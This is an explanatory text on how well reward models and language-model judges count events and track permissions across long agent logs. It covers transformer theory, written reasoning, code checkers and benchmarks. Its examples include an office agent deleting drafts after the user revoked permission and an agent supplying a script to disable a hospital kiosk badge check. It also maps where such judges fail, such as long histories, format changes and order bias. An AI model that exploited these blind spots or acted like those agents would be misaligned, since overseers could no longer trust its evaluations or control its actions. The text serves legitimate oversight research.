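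If a vector has fewer numbers than there are kinds of event, the kinds can't each have a separate coordinate. Suppose a network represents emails, deletions and approvals by the vectors (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), adds up the vectors of a log and reads the number of emails from the first coordinate. A log of ten emails gives the correct count of 10, but adding six deletions and two approvals changes it to 10 − 3 − 1 = 6. Yehudai and colleagues prove that when there are at least twice as many kinds as numbers, some sequences produce an error of at least a constant times √n, whatever vectors the network uses.

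Attention can avoid this interference by selecting only the matching tokens. If c tokens match, each gets a weight of about 1/c, and the second part of the layer has to convert 1/c back into c. Going from 3 matches to 4 lowers the weight by 0.083, but going from 300 to 301 lowers it by only 0.000011. The number of units needed to convert accurately grows in proportion to the sequence length. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborova, 2025) identifies two strategies that small transformers use for such tasks, inventory-based and relation-based counting.

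Language models commonly have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's smaller V4 model represents each token with 4,096 numbers. A reward model for a fixed rule may still do well, because its earlier layers can reduce the tokens to a few kinds of event and give each kind its own direction. The limit matters more for a generative judge, whose prompt may contain a rule about any kind of event.

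In experiments with small transformers, Yehudai and colleagues found that errors rose as the vocabulary size exceeded the dimension of the networks' vectors by more, until the networks did no better than guessing the average count. Networks trained on sequences of 50 tokens also failed as soon as the test sequences were longer. The researchers then asked four pretrained models of 2 to 4 billion parameters to give a count immediately. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as the sequences grew. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, whose training data contained more code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems, did far better but also got worse on longer sequences.

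### Limits that depend on a product

Some limits depend on the product of two counts. Suppose a user approves a list of recipients and a set of letter templates, and the agent may send each template to each recipient once. The number of letters must not exceed the number of recipients times the number of templates. C-RASP can't express this rule because its programs only add, subtract and compare counts. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove that transformers can express it, along with every other combination of polynomial inequalities between counts.

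The construction multiplies by averaging twice. Take a log with 3 recipients, 4 templates and 13 letters, followed by an end marker, which makes 21 positions. The first layer computes the share of recipients, 3/21, at every position. The network then keeps that value at the template positions and sets it to zero elsewhere. It can do this with

$$\max(0,\; y - (1 - v))$$

where y is the share and v is 1 at a template and 0 at any other event. Averaging the result gives 3/21 × 4/21 = 12/441. The same procedure multiplies the share of letters by the share of end markers, which gives 13/21 × 1/21 = 13/441. The difference is −1/441, and its sign reveals the extra letter.

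The signal from one extra letter is now 1/n² instead of 1/n, so the comparison takes about twice as many bits. In a log of 440 events plus the end marker, the signal is about 1 in 194,000.

Sälzer and colleagues also trained transformers to decide whether the number of b's in a string was at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. After training on strings of up to 500 letters, the networks were right on 94 to 97 per cent of strings of 501 to 1,000 letters. For k of 2 or more, the rule has no C-RASP program, so C-RASP leaves out some rules that transformers learn fairly well. But the networks made errors even for k = 1, which only requires comparing two tallies. Average accuracy over many strings doesn't show how often a network is right when the two sides differ by one. The theorem covers only totals, which don't depend on the order of events, so it applies to "no more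 deletions than approvals by the end" but not to the tally rule's "at no point".

### Counting past the training range

A child who has learned to count to ten can work out that one more item means the next number word. Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, tested whether networks make the same inference. A network that has never seen the token for 51 can't output it, so they started each sequence at a random number and had the network count up from there. Training then covered all the number tokens, but no training sequence had more than 50 items, while the test sequences had up to 100.

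In a separate task, each sequence mixed ten kinds of item, and the network had to output at each position how many items of the current kind had appeared so far. Test sequences were longer than training sequences, but no kind occurred more than ten times. This resembles the small-threshold case, where a few emails are scattered through a long log. The table shows each four-layer network's best accuracy over five runs on sequences longer than those used in training.

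| Network | More items than in training | Small counts in longer sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position information | 46.1% | 100% |
| Transformer, learned position vectors | 51.9% | 100% |
| Transformer, rotated vectors | 98.9% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% |
| S4 (state-space model) | 100% | 72.9% |
| Mamba (state-space model) | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| RWKV (recurrent, parallel training) | 93.8% | 100% |

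An LSTM with only one layer got every task right. Among the transformers, only the one using rotated vectors came close to succeeding on large counts, and it failed when the test sequences were four times as long as the training sequences. The same method did worst on small counts. Chang and Bisk suggest that rotation makes attention favour recent positions, whereas this task requires equal attention to every matching item. The newer recurrent networks were also less reliable than their best runs suggest. Mamba's median on large counts, for example, was 51.7 per cent.

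These networks, like those in the experiment on 125 languages, received the correct answer at every position. A scalar reward model gets far less feedback, so it is unlikely to find a general method more easily than they did.

### How far language models count

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 language models a row of identical letters separated by commas and asked how many there were. They tried every length, starting from one, and accepted only the exact number. Most models make an isolated slip early on, so instead of stopping at the first error, they fitted two accuracy rates to each model's whole record, one above 50% for lengths up to some cut-off and one below 50% for longer rows. The best-fitting cut-off is the model's counting capacity.

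In every test that gave a clear result, the model eventually began to miscount. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy typically fell from above 80 per cent to below 20 per cent as the length increased by a tenth of the capacity. The median capacity rose from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window grew about 80-fold.

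| Model | Capacity with reasoning off | Capacity with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| GLM-5 | 40 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36 | at least 72 |

Results from repeated tests of the same model can differ by 20 to 30 per cent, so the gap between the two figures for Claude Opus 5 may be noise. The figures for GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 are particularly interesting because generative judges helped train both models.

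Claude Sonnet 5 counted the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the items, but only up to 19 when section signs did. A model that counted items in the abstract would do equally well with any symbol. Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the sequence, differences between models explained 77 per cent of the variation in counting capacity, measured on a logarithmic scale, while the way the sequence was written explained 6 per cent. Changing the format of a log could therefore change the point at which a judge's counts fail.

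The errors also have a pattern. On counts beyond its capacity, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 wrong answers, and it usually got the last digit right. Other models gave round numbers instead. A judge with such errors could give many different logs the same wrong count, and so fail to distinguish them rather than add random noise.

### When written reasoning helps

Dai and Fan compared the same model with reasoning on and off in 77 cases. The median change in capacity was zero, although the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens when it reasoned. In half of the cases, the change was between a loss of 3 items and a gain of 7. Sixteen of the reasoning models had run out of output allowance, but quadrupling the allowance raised the median change only from zero to one item.

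The proposed explanation is that a written note helps only if the model can connect it to a place in the input. A model that writes "37" partway along a row of identical letters has no way to mark which letter it has reached. In 434 of 697 wrong attempts, the final number didn't follow from the visible reasoning. Most commonly, the model kept rechecking until its allowance ran out, or it wrote a numbered list that stopped at a round number.

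Events in a real log differ from one another, so the notes have something to refer to. Dai and Fan tested this with three models whose counting capacities were 89, 115 and 352. One task gave a starting value and a list of increases and decreases to apply in order, which is similar to adding approvals and subtracting deletions. The two models with the lower counting capacities still reached accuracies of 100 and 95 per cent on 320 updates, the longest list in the test. The third model's count failed at 276 updates, below its counting capacity of 352.

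*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar benefit on short lists. Seven open models had to count the items in lists of 3 to 15 different words. When they answered immediately, their accuracy on common words ranged from 30 to 89 per cent. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters was right on all 20 lists of 10 words but on only 1 of 20 lists of 11, where it tended to answer 12. When Llama 3.1 was wrong, it nearly always counted too few. When three of the models had to list the items before answering, accuracy rose to between 97 and 100 per cent. A distilled reasoning model that wrote out its reasoning, but was not told to list the items, was still weak on odd lengths. Being told to list each item may therefore matter more than reasoning in general.

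A judge that answers immediately is especially likely to miscount events in a mixed log. Dai and Fan asked six open models to count items placed among other items. The models gave the exact number only 10 to 48 per cent of the time, even for counts that they handled easily in a uniform row. The variety that helps written reasoning therefore makes counting harder for a judge that answers immediately.

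### Counts that do not reach the answer

A network sometimes gives a wrong answer even though its internal vectors still encode the right count. Dai and Fan fitted linear readouts, which predict the count from a weighted sum of the numbers in a layer's internal vector at the end of the prompt. Within the models' capacity, readouts from early layers gave the exact count 69 to 96 per cent of the time, and readouts from the last layer were less accurate. For rows somewhat beyond the capacity, the early readout still rose with the true count, though more slowly than it did within the capacity, while the last-layer readout fell as the count rose in all six models.

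This matters for a scalar reward model because its score is a weighted sum of the last layer's vector. If the layers kept this behaviour during reward training, a log with many more emails could get the same score as a log with fewer. But training on comparisons also changes the layers and could teach them to carry the count forward. Dai and Fan did not train their models this way.

On short lists, Ait Hou and colleagues could read the true count from the model's last layer in 85 to 96 per cent of the cases where the model answered wrongly, against about 7 per cent for a readout fitted to shuffled counts. A scalar head on such a model might therefore use the correct count even when the same model, used as a judge, would report a wrong one. But a readout fitted only on lists of 3 to 10 items failed on every list of 11 to 15, and its predictions levelled off at about 10. A reward head trained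 on logs with at most ten emails could similarly give 15 emails the same score as 10.

Exact numbers run into the same limit of a weighted sum as the morning and evening switch presses. Suppose that an agent should send exactly 12 invitations and that the final vector contains the count in a single number, with everything else equal. The scores then satisfy

$$r(11) + r(13) = 2\,r(12)$$

so 12 can't score above both of its neighbours. An earlier layer has to compute the distance from 12 first. A scalar model can learn to do this for a number that recurs in its training data, but in "I deleted 212 files" the target is different in every log, and the network must compare the written number with its own count.

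A generative judge can avoid much of this by listing the relevant events with their positions before it gives a verdict, or by counting them with code. The evidence that listing helps comes from short word lists and neatly formatted lines of updates. In an office log, the judge must also find each deletion among hundreds of other actions and recognise it when the wording changes. If it misses one, the total will be wrong even if the counting is perfect.

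## Judges that write out their reasoning or run code

A generative judge runs through all its layers once for each token it writes, and each run can use the tokens written before it. A judge with 43 layers that writes 100 tokens before its verdict can therefore compute about 4,300 layers in sequence instead of 43. The last layer's output reaches the next run only through the written token, so intermediate results have to appear in the text.

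### What more writing makes expressible

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it writes. In the table, n is the length of the log, and the middle column assumes 440 events of one token each.

| Tokens written | For 440 events | What the transformer can express |
|---|---|---|
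| none | 0 | only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to log n | about 9 | little more, and nothing that needs more than log n bits of memory |
| proportional to n | about 440 | every rule that a finite automaton can check, including the swap rule |
| proportional to a power of n | about 194,000 for n² | over all powers, exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A judge that writes one note per event can imitate an automaton. Each note records the current state, and the next note depends only on that state and the next event. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that T written tokens are enough to compute any circuit with T gates. But a few notes add very little. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem that a logarithmic number of tokens would help to solve.

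*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that longer reasoning keeps making new problems solvable. From n tokens upward, even a slightly higher power of the length, such as n^1.01 instead of n, is enough to add some new problem. The theorem doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture such as TC0 ≠ NC1. The five example rules don't need this extra power, since one short note per event is enough for each.

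These results concern what some setting of the weights can do. Merrill and Sabharwal assume attention that averages exactly over the best-matching positions, and a small change to how each layer normalises its input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) also notes that such theoretical models usually fix the number of written tokens in advance, whereas a real judge may stop too early.

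### Permission on, permission off

For the latest-word rule, a judge can write "permission on" after each grant and "permission off" after each revocation. The office agent's log then needs only three notes:

| Event | Note | What the note depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Step 12: the user allows deletions | "Step 12: permission on" | this message |
| Step 40: the user says to stop | "Step 40: permission off" | this message |
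| Step 440: the agent deletes the drafts | "Step 440: deletion while permission is off, rule broken" | this action and the previous note |

In a single reading, attention has to give the message at step 40 more weight than the 399 later events combined. If the judge writes notes as it reads, the words "permission off" are only a few tokens back, and transformers handle such local patterns well however long the input is.

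Even with the notes, the judge still has to search the log. After writing about step 40, it has to find the next relevant event, 400 steps later, without missing an earlier one. It could instead write a line for every event ("41: off", "42: off"). Each line then requires only the previous line and the event with the next number, but the judge has to write 440 lines instead of three.

The swap rule has no such short version when every event is a swap. For the log that breaks the rule, the judge would write the order of the reports after each swap: BACDE, BCADE, CBADE, CABDE. Each order differs from the one before it by one swap, so no single run of the network has to combine many swaps.

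### Whether training finds the method

Li and colleagues trained transformers on tasks that included combining a series of rearrangements. Networks that wrote out the steps needed only a few layers, while networks that answered immediately needed many or failed. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent finds a working method for a one-layer transformer.

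The tasks are chains of named variables, such as "x₁ = g₁(x₀), x₂ = g₂(x₁)", where each g is an action that changes a state. Given the starting state, the network writes the value of each variable in turn. For each one, it has to attend to the latest value and the next action, then apply the action.

The proof covers two kinds of task. In a simply transitive task, exactly one action leads from any state to any other. The toggle rule is an example, because only a press leads from "on" to "off". In a symmetry task, the actions are all the rearrangements of a set of items, and the network tracks one item's position. With five items, 24 of the 120 rearrangements move the item in slot 1 to slot 2.

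This difference determines how far the reasoning extends. On simply transitive tasks, a network trained on chains of one and two steps is guaranteed to stay accurate up to a length proportional to d^c, where d is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. On symmetry tasks, the guarantee extends only to twice the training length, because attending to the wrong action often gives the right answer. About a fifth of the other actions would move the item to the same slot, so training can succeed while some attention still goes to the wrong places. A longer chain has more wrong places, and together they draw too much attention away from the right one.

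Huang and colleagues also proved that a network can get around this limit by training on its own labels. The network labels chains twice as long as those it can already solve, trains on those labels, and repeats. Eight doublings would take it from 2 steps to 512. In their experiments, several rounds raised performance on the symmetry task to the level of the simply transitive one.

The analysis suggests that developers choose training logs in which consulting the wrong message leads to a wrong verdict. But the setting is favourable, because during training the network receives the correct value after every step, and the accuracy measure scores each step as if all earlier steps were right. Each variable also has its own name, which the network can use to find where to look next. These names may explain why the results appear to conflict with those of Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose transformers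 learned each length almost separately even when they wrote out running sums modulo 5. Those sums are also a simply transitive task, but the inputs had no names to look up.

### Where written reasoning fails

A judge may write too little to apply a rule correctly. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied idealised transformers in which each attention head picks out a single position. They showed that every finite-state rule either needs no notes, as with the order and latest-word rules, or needs a number of notes proportional to the length of the log, as with the toggle and swap rules. The proof fixes some of the events so that every head attends to one of them. If there are few notes, fixing a few more events determines everything the network writes. The remaining events then cannot affect its answer, although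 one more press would change the correct answer.

Real attention can average, so this bound doesn't strictly apply to it, but trained transformers behaved much as the bound suggests. Amiri and colleagues trained networks on the odd-or-even problem with up to 500 bits and kept only every k-th note. The networks succeeded when k was as high as about 3, which would mean roughly 150 notes for 440 events. Dots helped much less than notes, even when there were far more dots than input bits, so the network evidently needs the intermediate results, not just the extra computation.

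The damage from a skipped or wrong note depends on the rule. Under the toggle rule, if the judge misses a press, every later note is wrong until another mistake cancels the first. If each of 440 notes has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a slip, the judge gets every note right in 64 per cent of logs and the final position right in 71 per cent. Under the latest-word rule, a missed revocation matters only until the next grant or revocation, so the judge's notes become correct again if the user repeats "I said stop".

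The judge can also lose track of its position in a log. Dai and Fan's models couldn't connect a written number to a position in a row of identical letters, and a log with hundreds of identical "press" events poses the same problem. Numbering the events before the judge reads them would give each one its own name, like the variables in Huang and colleagues' work.

Finally, the verdict may contradict the notes. When the judge writes its verdict, it can attend to both the original log and the notes, and the architecture doesn't force it to follow the notes. In Dai and Fan's counting tests, the final number often didn't follow from the visible reasoning. The usual training does little to prevent this. Raychev and colleagues, for example, rewarded their Thinking judges for a correct verdict, whatever the reasoning before it. With two possible verdicts, a judge with useless notes is right about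 half the time, and training then makes it more likely to write such notes again.

### Reasoning and scalar models of the same size

Comparisons between models of equal size don't yet show that written reasoning makes a better reward. In *RRC*, both reward models started from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative one was better at ranking answers, but its lead largely disappeared when its verdicts were used to train a policy. The reward is usually the probability of the verdict token, which tends to be close to 0 or 1 after written reasoning. Two logs of different quality can then both score close to 1, even if the judge identified the difference in its reasoning. *RRC* instead has the judge compare the policy's answers with one another and rewards each answer by its number of wins. This raised the trained policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 35.8 to 41.3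 per cent.

Raychev and colleagues found another problem when they trained policies for creative writing. When the judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by a Thinking judge reached a rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, while the policy trained by an Answer-Only judge peaked at 961. Some earlier versions of the Thinking judge were less accurate on fixed pairs but trained better policies.

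Evidence from ranking tests is more favourable to reasoning, though the results depend on model size. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that one family of reasoning models overtook scalar models only above 14 billion parameters, and that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge did worse than even the weaker scalar models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a comparison on school mathematics between a generative and a scalar reward model built on the same base model. Choosing the best of 16 answers gave 93.4 per cent accuracy with the generative model and 91.0 per cent with the scalar one.

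Some of the scalar models in such comparisons are also out of date. In the results listed in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), a recent scalar model with 8 billion parameters averages 83.2 on three benchmarks, while older ones with 20 to 27 billion average 74 to 77. None of these tests isolates rules like the five examples, where written reasoning has its clearest advantage in theory.

### Judges that call a checker

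A judge can use a program to track a count or a state instead of doing so in its own text. In the simplest pipeline, no model takes part in the scoring. *AM-Thinking-v1* (Ji, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used a rule-based validator as one of the rewards for a 32-billion-parameter language model. One prompt asks for at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. Someone had translated this request into checks before training began, and the training data lists the two checks with their arguments, 3 and 100. The validator runs both checks on the response, and the reward is 1 if both pass and 0 otherwise.

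*Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) combines programs with a learned model. Programs check 23 types of constraint, such as format, and a classifier estimates whether the response meets 25 softer types, such as style. The reward is the average over all the constraints. When the classifier judged every constraint without the programs, the trained policy's score on IFEval, a test of such instructions, fell by 4.2 points.

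The classifier learns without human labels. Its training data treats responses to an instruction that includes a constraint as obeying it, and responses to the same instruction with the constraint removed as breaking it. This works for an unusual style because responses rarely have one by chance. It would work less well for a ban on deleting drafts, because an agent that wasn't told about the ban may leave the drafts alone anyway.

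Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, had a language model write the checks. Their pipeline has these steps:

1. A router, which is a language model, reads the instruction and decides whether to check facts, constraints or both.
2. For constraints, a model extracts the requirements that a program can test, such as length or format.
3. A model writes a Python program for each requirement. If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and corrects the code.
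4. Each program returns 1 or 0 for the response, and the system averages the results.
5. The system adds this average to the score of an ordinary scalar reward model.

The researchers tested the system on 444 pairs of responses in which only one response met every constraint. In the hardest pairs, the other response broke only one constraint. The scalar model alone chose correctly in 59.5 per cent of these hardest pairs, while the full system with GPT-4o mini did so in 78.0 per cent. Across all 444 pairs, the full system's accuracy fell from 75.5 to 60.4 per cent when GPT-4o mini scored constraints directly instead of writing code to check them. The router also made mistakes, as accuracy would have been 77.5 per cent if it had always chosen the constraint check.

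Peng and colleagues' programs depend only on the instruction. In *ScopeIF*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too rigid when a constraint applies to parts of a response. For the request "Generate 10 titles, each containing 8 words", a program can count words, but one response may put its titles in a numbered list and another in bold type. Their judge therefore reads the response before writing a program and choosing its input. It then uses the program's output to list a measured value and a permitted range for each title.

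The reward depends on how far each value is outside its range. If v is that distance divided by a typical size for the range, the title scores

$$r = e^{-3v}$$

A 10-word title is 2 words too long. If the typical size is 8, v is 0.25 and the title scores 0.47. The constraint's score is the geometric mean of the title scores, which is 0.93 if the other nine titles are correct. Under the final formula, a response always gains more by fully meeting another constraint than by coming close to meeting it.

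Such partial credit helps a policy learn to write titles of the right length, but it works less well for a ban. If an agent makes 50 deletions and one of them is forbidden, with v = 1, the geometric mean is still 0.94, only slightly below the score of an agent that obeyed the ban.

Wen and colleagues tested several methods of checking whether responses satisfied constraints. The table shows how often each method agreed with human labels for 5,350 constraints, 1,843 of which the responses had violated.

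| Judge model | Judge without code | Rule-based check | Code written without the response | Code written for the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.0% | 79.9% | 86.4% | 88.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 86.7% | 84.1% | 89.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.3% | 86.0% | 92.2% | 93.5% |

Purely rule-based checks came last with every model, even though programs don't miscount. Adding code improved the strongest judge by only 1.2 points. The responses had 5.35 constraints on average, so even with 93.5 per cent accuracy on each constraint, about 30 per cent of responses would get at least one wrong result if errors were independent.

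The rewards were still good enough to improve a policy. Training with *ScopeIF* raised Qwen3-8B's average score across four instruction-following benchmarks from 42.2 to 55.2. Most of the gain didn't require partial credit, since training on yes-or-no results from the same checker raised the score to 53.3.

### What code leaves to a model

These systems suggest a reply to the limits of transformers, which is to let the network write a program and have the program do the tracking. For the latest-word rule, the program is short:

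```
permission = off
for each event in the log:
    if the event is a grant:       permission = on
    if the event is a revocation:  permission = off
    if the event is a deletion and permission = off:
        return 0
return 1
```

The program gives the right answer for a log of any length, and similar programs handle the other four rules. The reply is correct about computation, because the number of layers, the precision of attention and the length of the training logs no longer limit the tracking.

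But the program, like a reward machine, needs something else, usually a model, to recognise the events. If the model labels "leave the drafts for now, I may need them" as "other" instead of as a revocation, the program returns 1 whether the agent deletes the drafts or leaves them alone, even if it tracks the labelled events perfectly.

In this case, neither label is right. Labeling the sentence a revocation would ban all deletions, when the user wanted to protect only the drafts. The program needs a separate permission for each folder, and someone has to notice this and rewrite the program. What counts as a deletion also needs interpretation, because an agent can empty a file without deleting it, or move a folder to a place that the system clears overnight.

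Code still makes the remaining problem easier. The model can label most messages from a short passage, so its accuracy on each message needn't fall as the log grows, and a developer can test it on single messages. But errors accumulate. If they are independent, a model that labels 99 per cent of messages correctly will label every message correctly in only 74 per cent of 30-message logs. Some messages, such as "yes, those too" or "same rule as last week", make sense only in context. To label them, the model has to find the earlier message, which brings back the difficulties of reading a long history.

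Published tests of these systems mostly cover visible features of a single response, such as words, titles and bullet points. Permissions that users give in ordinary conversation are probably harder to label. Even when users set permissions by clicking buttons, someone has to decide cases the user may never have considered, such as whether a ban issued halfway through a batch of deletions covers the rest of the batch.

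## How reward models perform on long histories

Most experiments on counting and state tracking use models that predict symbols or write answers. Since late 2025, researchers have also tested reward models on long inputs. These reward models make many errors, but it is harder to tell whether a model couldn't compute the right ranking, hadn't learned it or never received the information it needed.

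### Judging agents that use tools

Plan-RewardBench, which Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, is closer to the office agent's situation than most benchmarks. It contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories in which an agent uses tools such as calculators and drawing programs. A scalar model scores each trajectory separately, while a judge reads both and picks one. The tasks cover planning, recovery from tool errors, refusal of harmful requests and cases where no tool helps. About 70 per cent of the trajectories are ordinary runs by various agents. The rest contain planted errors, such as a changed budget or a failed call that the agent repeats.

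The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of five of the 21 models tested. Guessing would score 50.

| Model | Average | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (judge) | 69.96 | 68.77 | 73.75 | 55.88 |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 69.21 | 65.03 | 69.78 | 58.53 |
| GPT-5 (judge) | 68.54 | 45.82 | 69.39 | 84.80 |
| Qwen3-4B (judge) | 67.40 | 60.21 | 68.70 | 57.35 |
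| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (scalar) | 66.46 | 61.44 | 75.35 | 56.86 |

Qwen-Plus had the highest average score, and one scalar model came within a point of it. All six scalar models were close to chance on safety refusals, scoring 49 to 59 per cent.

Some of these figures rest on few examples. With only 73 hard multi-turn pairs, a judge that guessed at random would score as low as GPT-5 about a quarter of the time. The 23-point gap between GPT-5 and Qwen-Plus on the same pairs is less likely to be due to chance, but Qwen-Plus may have had an advantage because it had generated some of the trajectories. Scores on the 51 safety pairs have a standard error of about 7 points.

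A panel of other language models produced the labels. Two people also judged 291 of the pairs, but the published figures measure agreement between the two people, not between them and the panel.

The rankings are still useful. In a separate test of tool use, Wang and colleagues had a fixed agent make four attempts at each task and used a reward model to choose one. Random choice scored 49.3, the Skywork scalar model scored 52.1, and Qwen-Plus scored 55.1. A perfect selector would have scored 61.5.

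### Whether longer inputs are harder

In Plan-RewardBench, accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The longest single trajectory, including the list of tools, has 29,622 tokens, so only judges that read two trajectories together could receive more than 32,000. Scalar models read one trajectory at a time and never received an input that long. Even the hard multi-turn pairs average about 13,000 tokens, so probably few pairs exceed 32,000, though Wang and colleagues don't give the number.

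Grouping the trajectories by number of turns doesn't show a steady decline either:

| Turns | Judges | Scalar models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

Judges were more accurate on the longest trajectories than on the shortest, partly because the tasks differ. The cases where no tool helps average only 2.2 turns and were difficult for many judges. The accuracy of scalar models, however, fell almost to chance at 31 turns or more. That would fit the theory that written notes help with long histories, but judges and scalar models also differ in size and training.

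*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The long part of the input is a document or a set of documents, and the judge compares two responses to a question or task based on it. The table shows accuracy in per cent by input length. "Retrained" means the same model after training on long examples.

| Judge | 4k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
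| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 59.6 | 64.2 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4 | 27.4 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B, retrained | 65.4 | 54.8 | 48.2 | 52.6 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 34.9 | 23.4 | 44.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, retrained | 60.3 | 55.5 | 53.3 | 64.7 | 87.0 |

The two strongest untrained judges did best on the longest inputs, but the mix of tasks also changes with length. Across the whole benchmark, questions about a single document make up 45 per cent of the items at 128,000 tokens but only 4 per cent at 4,000. Safety items make up about a quarter at 4,000 tokens and are absent at 128,000. When Tang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by keeping the task fixed, for two tasks, all four judges fell from high accuracy below 1,000 tokens to less than 50 per cent at 4,000.

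### Scores below chance

A judge that flips a coin gets half of the pairs right, so a score of 0.8 per cent can't come from guessing. Tang and colleagues found that judges often stopped following the required answer format when the input was long. The scoring program can't read such answers and counts them as wrong. The score is therefore a product of two numbers:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{usable answer}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{usable answer})$$

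Con-J-Qwen2-7B scored 16.8 per cent at 32,000 tokens. This could mean that a third of its answers were usable and it was only guessing, unable to rank the responses. It could also mean that only a fifth were usable but 84 per cent of those were correct, in which case it ranked the responses well but usually failed to state its choice in a usable form. Readers can't tell which happened if a benchmark publishes only the product of the usable share and the accuracy.

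In other cases, the judge's explanation favoured one response but its verdict named the other. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge had part of the necessary ability. They show examples but don't report how often it happened.

Scalar models can't fail in these ways, because they always output a number. But they can still score the wrong log higher every time, and so can a judge whose answers are all usable. The causes of low accuracy therefore need to be checked before anyone attributes it to length.

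### Good results reached the wrong way

The office agent's drive may look equally tidy whether or not the agent respected the ban, so a reward model must judge how the agent reached the result.

*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests this with models that read a long text in pieces and keep notes. In each of its 2,400 items, which range from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, the judge receives the original text, two records of note-taking and their results. For conversations, the worse record skips updates for more than one turn. This resembles the latest-word rule, because an agent that doesn't record a revocation still has "permission on" in its notes.

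Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average of the 13 judges, 74.75 per cent. When both records led to a correct answer and the notes came from the note-taking system Mem0, the best judge scored 45.91 per cent. Unusable answers count as errors here too, but they probably don't fully explain the low scores. On similar items from another note-taking system, A-Mem, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 84.28 per cent of the time.

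A-Mem adds a topic tag, such as "personal communication", to each note. In a separate comparison, judges were consistently more accurate with the tags. The format of a record therefore affects a judge's accuracy even when the events are the same.

The researchers also presented each pair in both orders. When only one record led to a correct answer, the judges mostly chose the same record both times. When both answers were correct and only the notes differed, the judges often picked whichever record came first. This suggests that a judge of the office agent could notice a missing file more reliably than a forbidden deletion in a drive that looks tidy.

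Wang and colleagues describe a related error, in which judges often failed to penalise a violation at the end of a long trajectory, after many successful turns. In one pair of trajectories, a user and an agent work through a long series of harmless problems with a hospital's computer systems. The user then asks for a script that temporarily disables a badge check on the hospital's kiosks. The two trajectories are identical until the last message, where one agent refuses and the other supplies the script. A score that works like an average over the log would produce the same error.

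However, the architecture doesn't make this error unavoidable in the trajectories that Wang and colleagues used, since several judges scored far above chance on the 51 safety pairs. Two versions of Qwen3-235B, which have the same architecture but different training, scored 65.69 and 78.92 per cent on these pairs. That difference is only suggestive because there were so few pairs, and one version also writes out long reasoning.

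*AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) offers a more direct way to test for unwanted changes. Experts reviewed 1,302 web-agent trajectories and answered separate questions about success, side effects and repetition. Researchers can therefore check whether a judge detects a side effect in a trajectory where the agent completed its task.

### Which instruction is in force

Some errors, like the latest-word rule, concern which of several messages applies now. When users in Plan-RewardBench changed their request partway through, weaker judges often chose the trajectory that carried out the original plan, apparently because its tool calls had succeeded. Wang and colleagues don't say how many events separated the change from the relevant actions, so it's unclear whether the error grows with distance.

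*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error in short conversations. In one part of the benchmark, a user's later request conflicts with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The system prompt should take priority, but most judges favoured the response that obeyed the user. The full benchmark has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses, with most labelled by humans and the rest checked by program.

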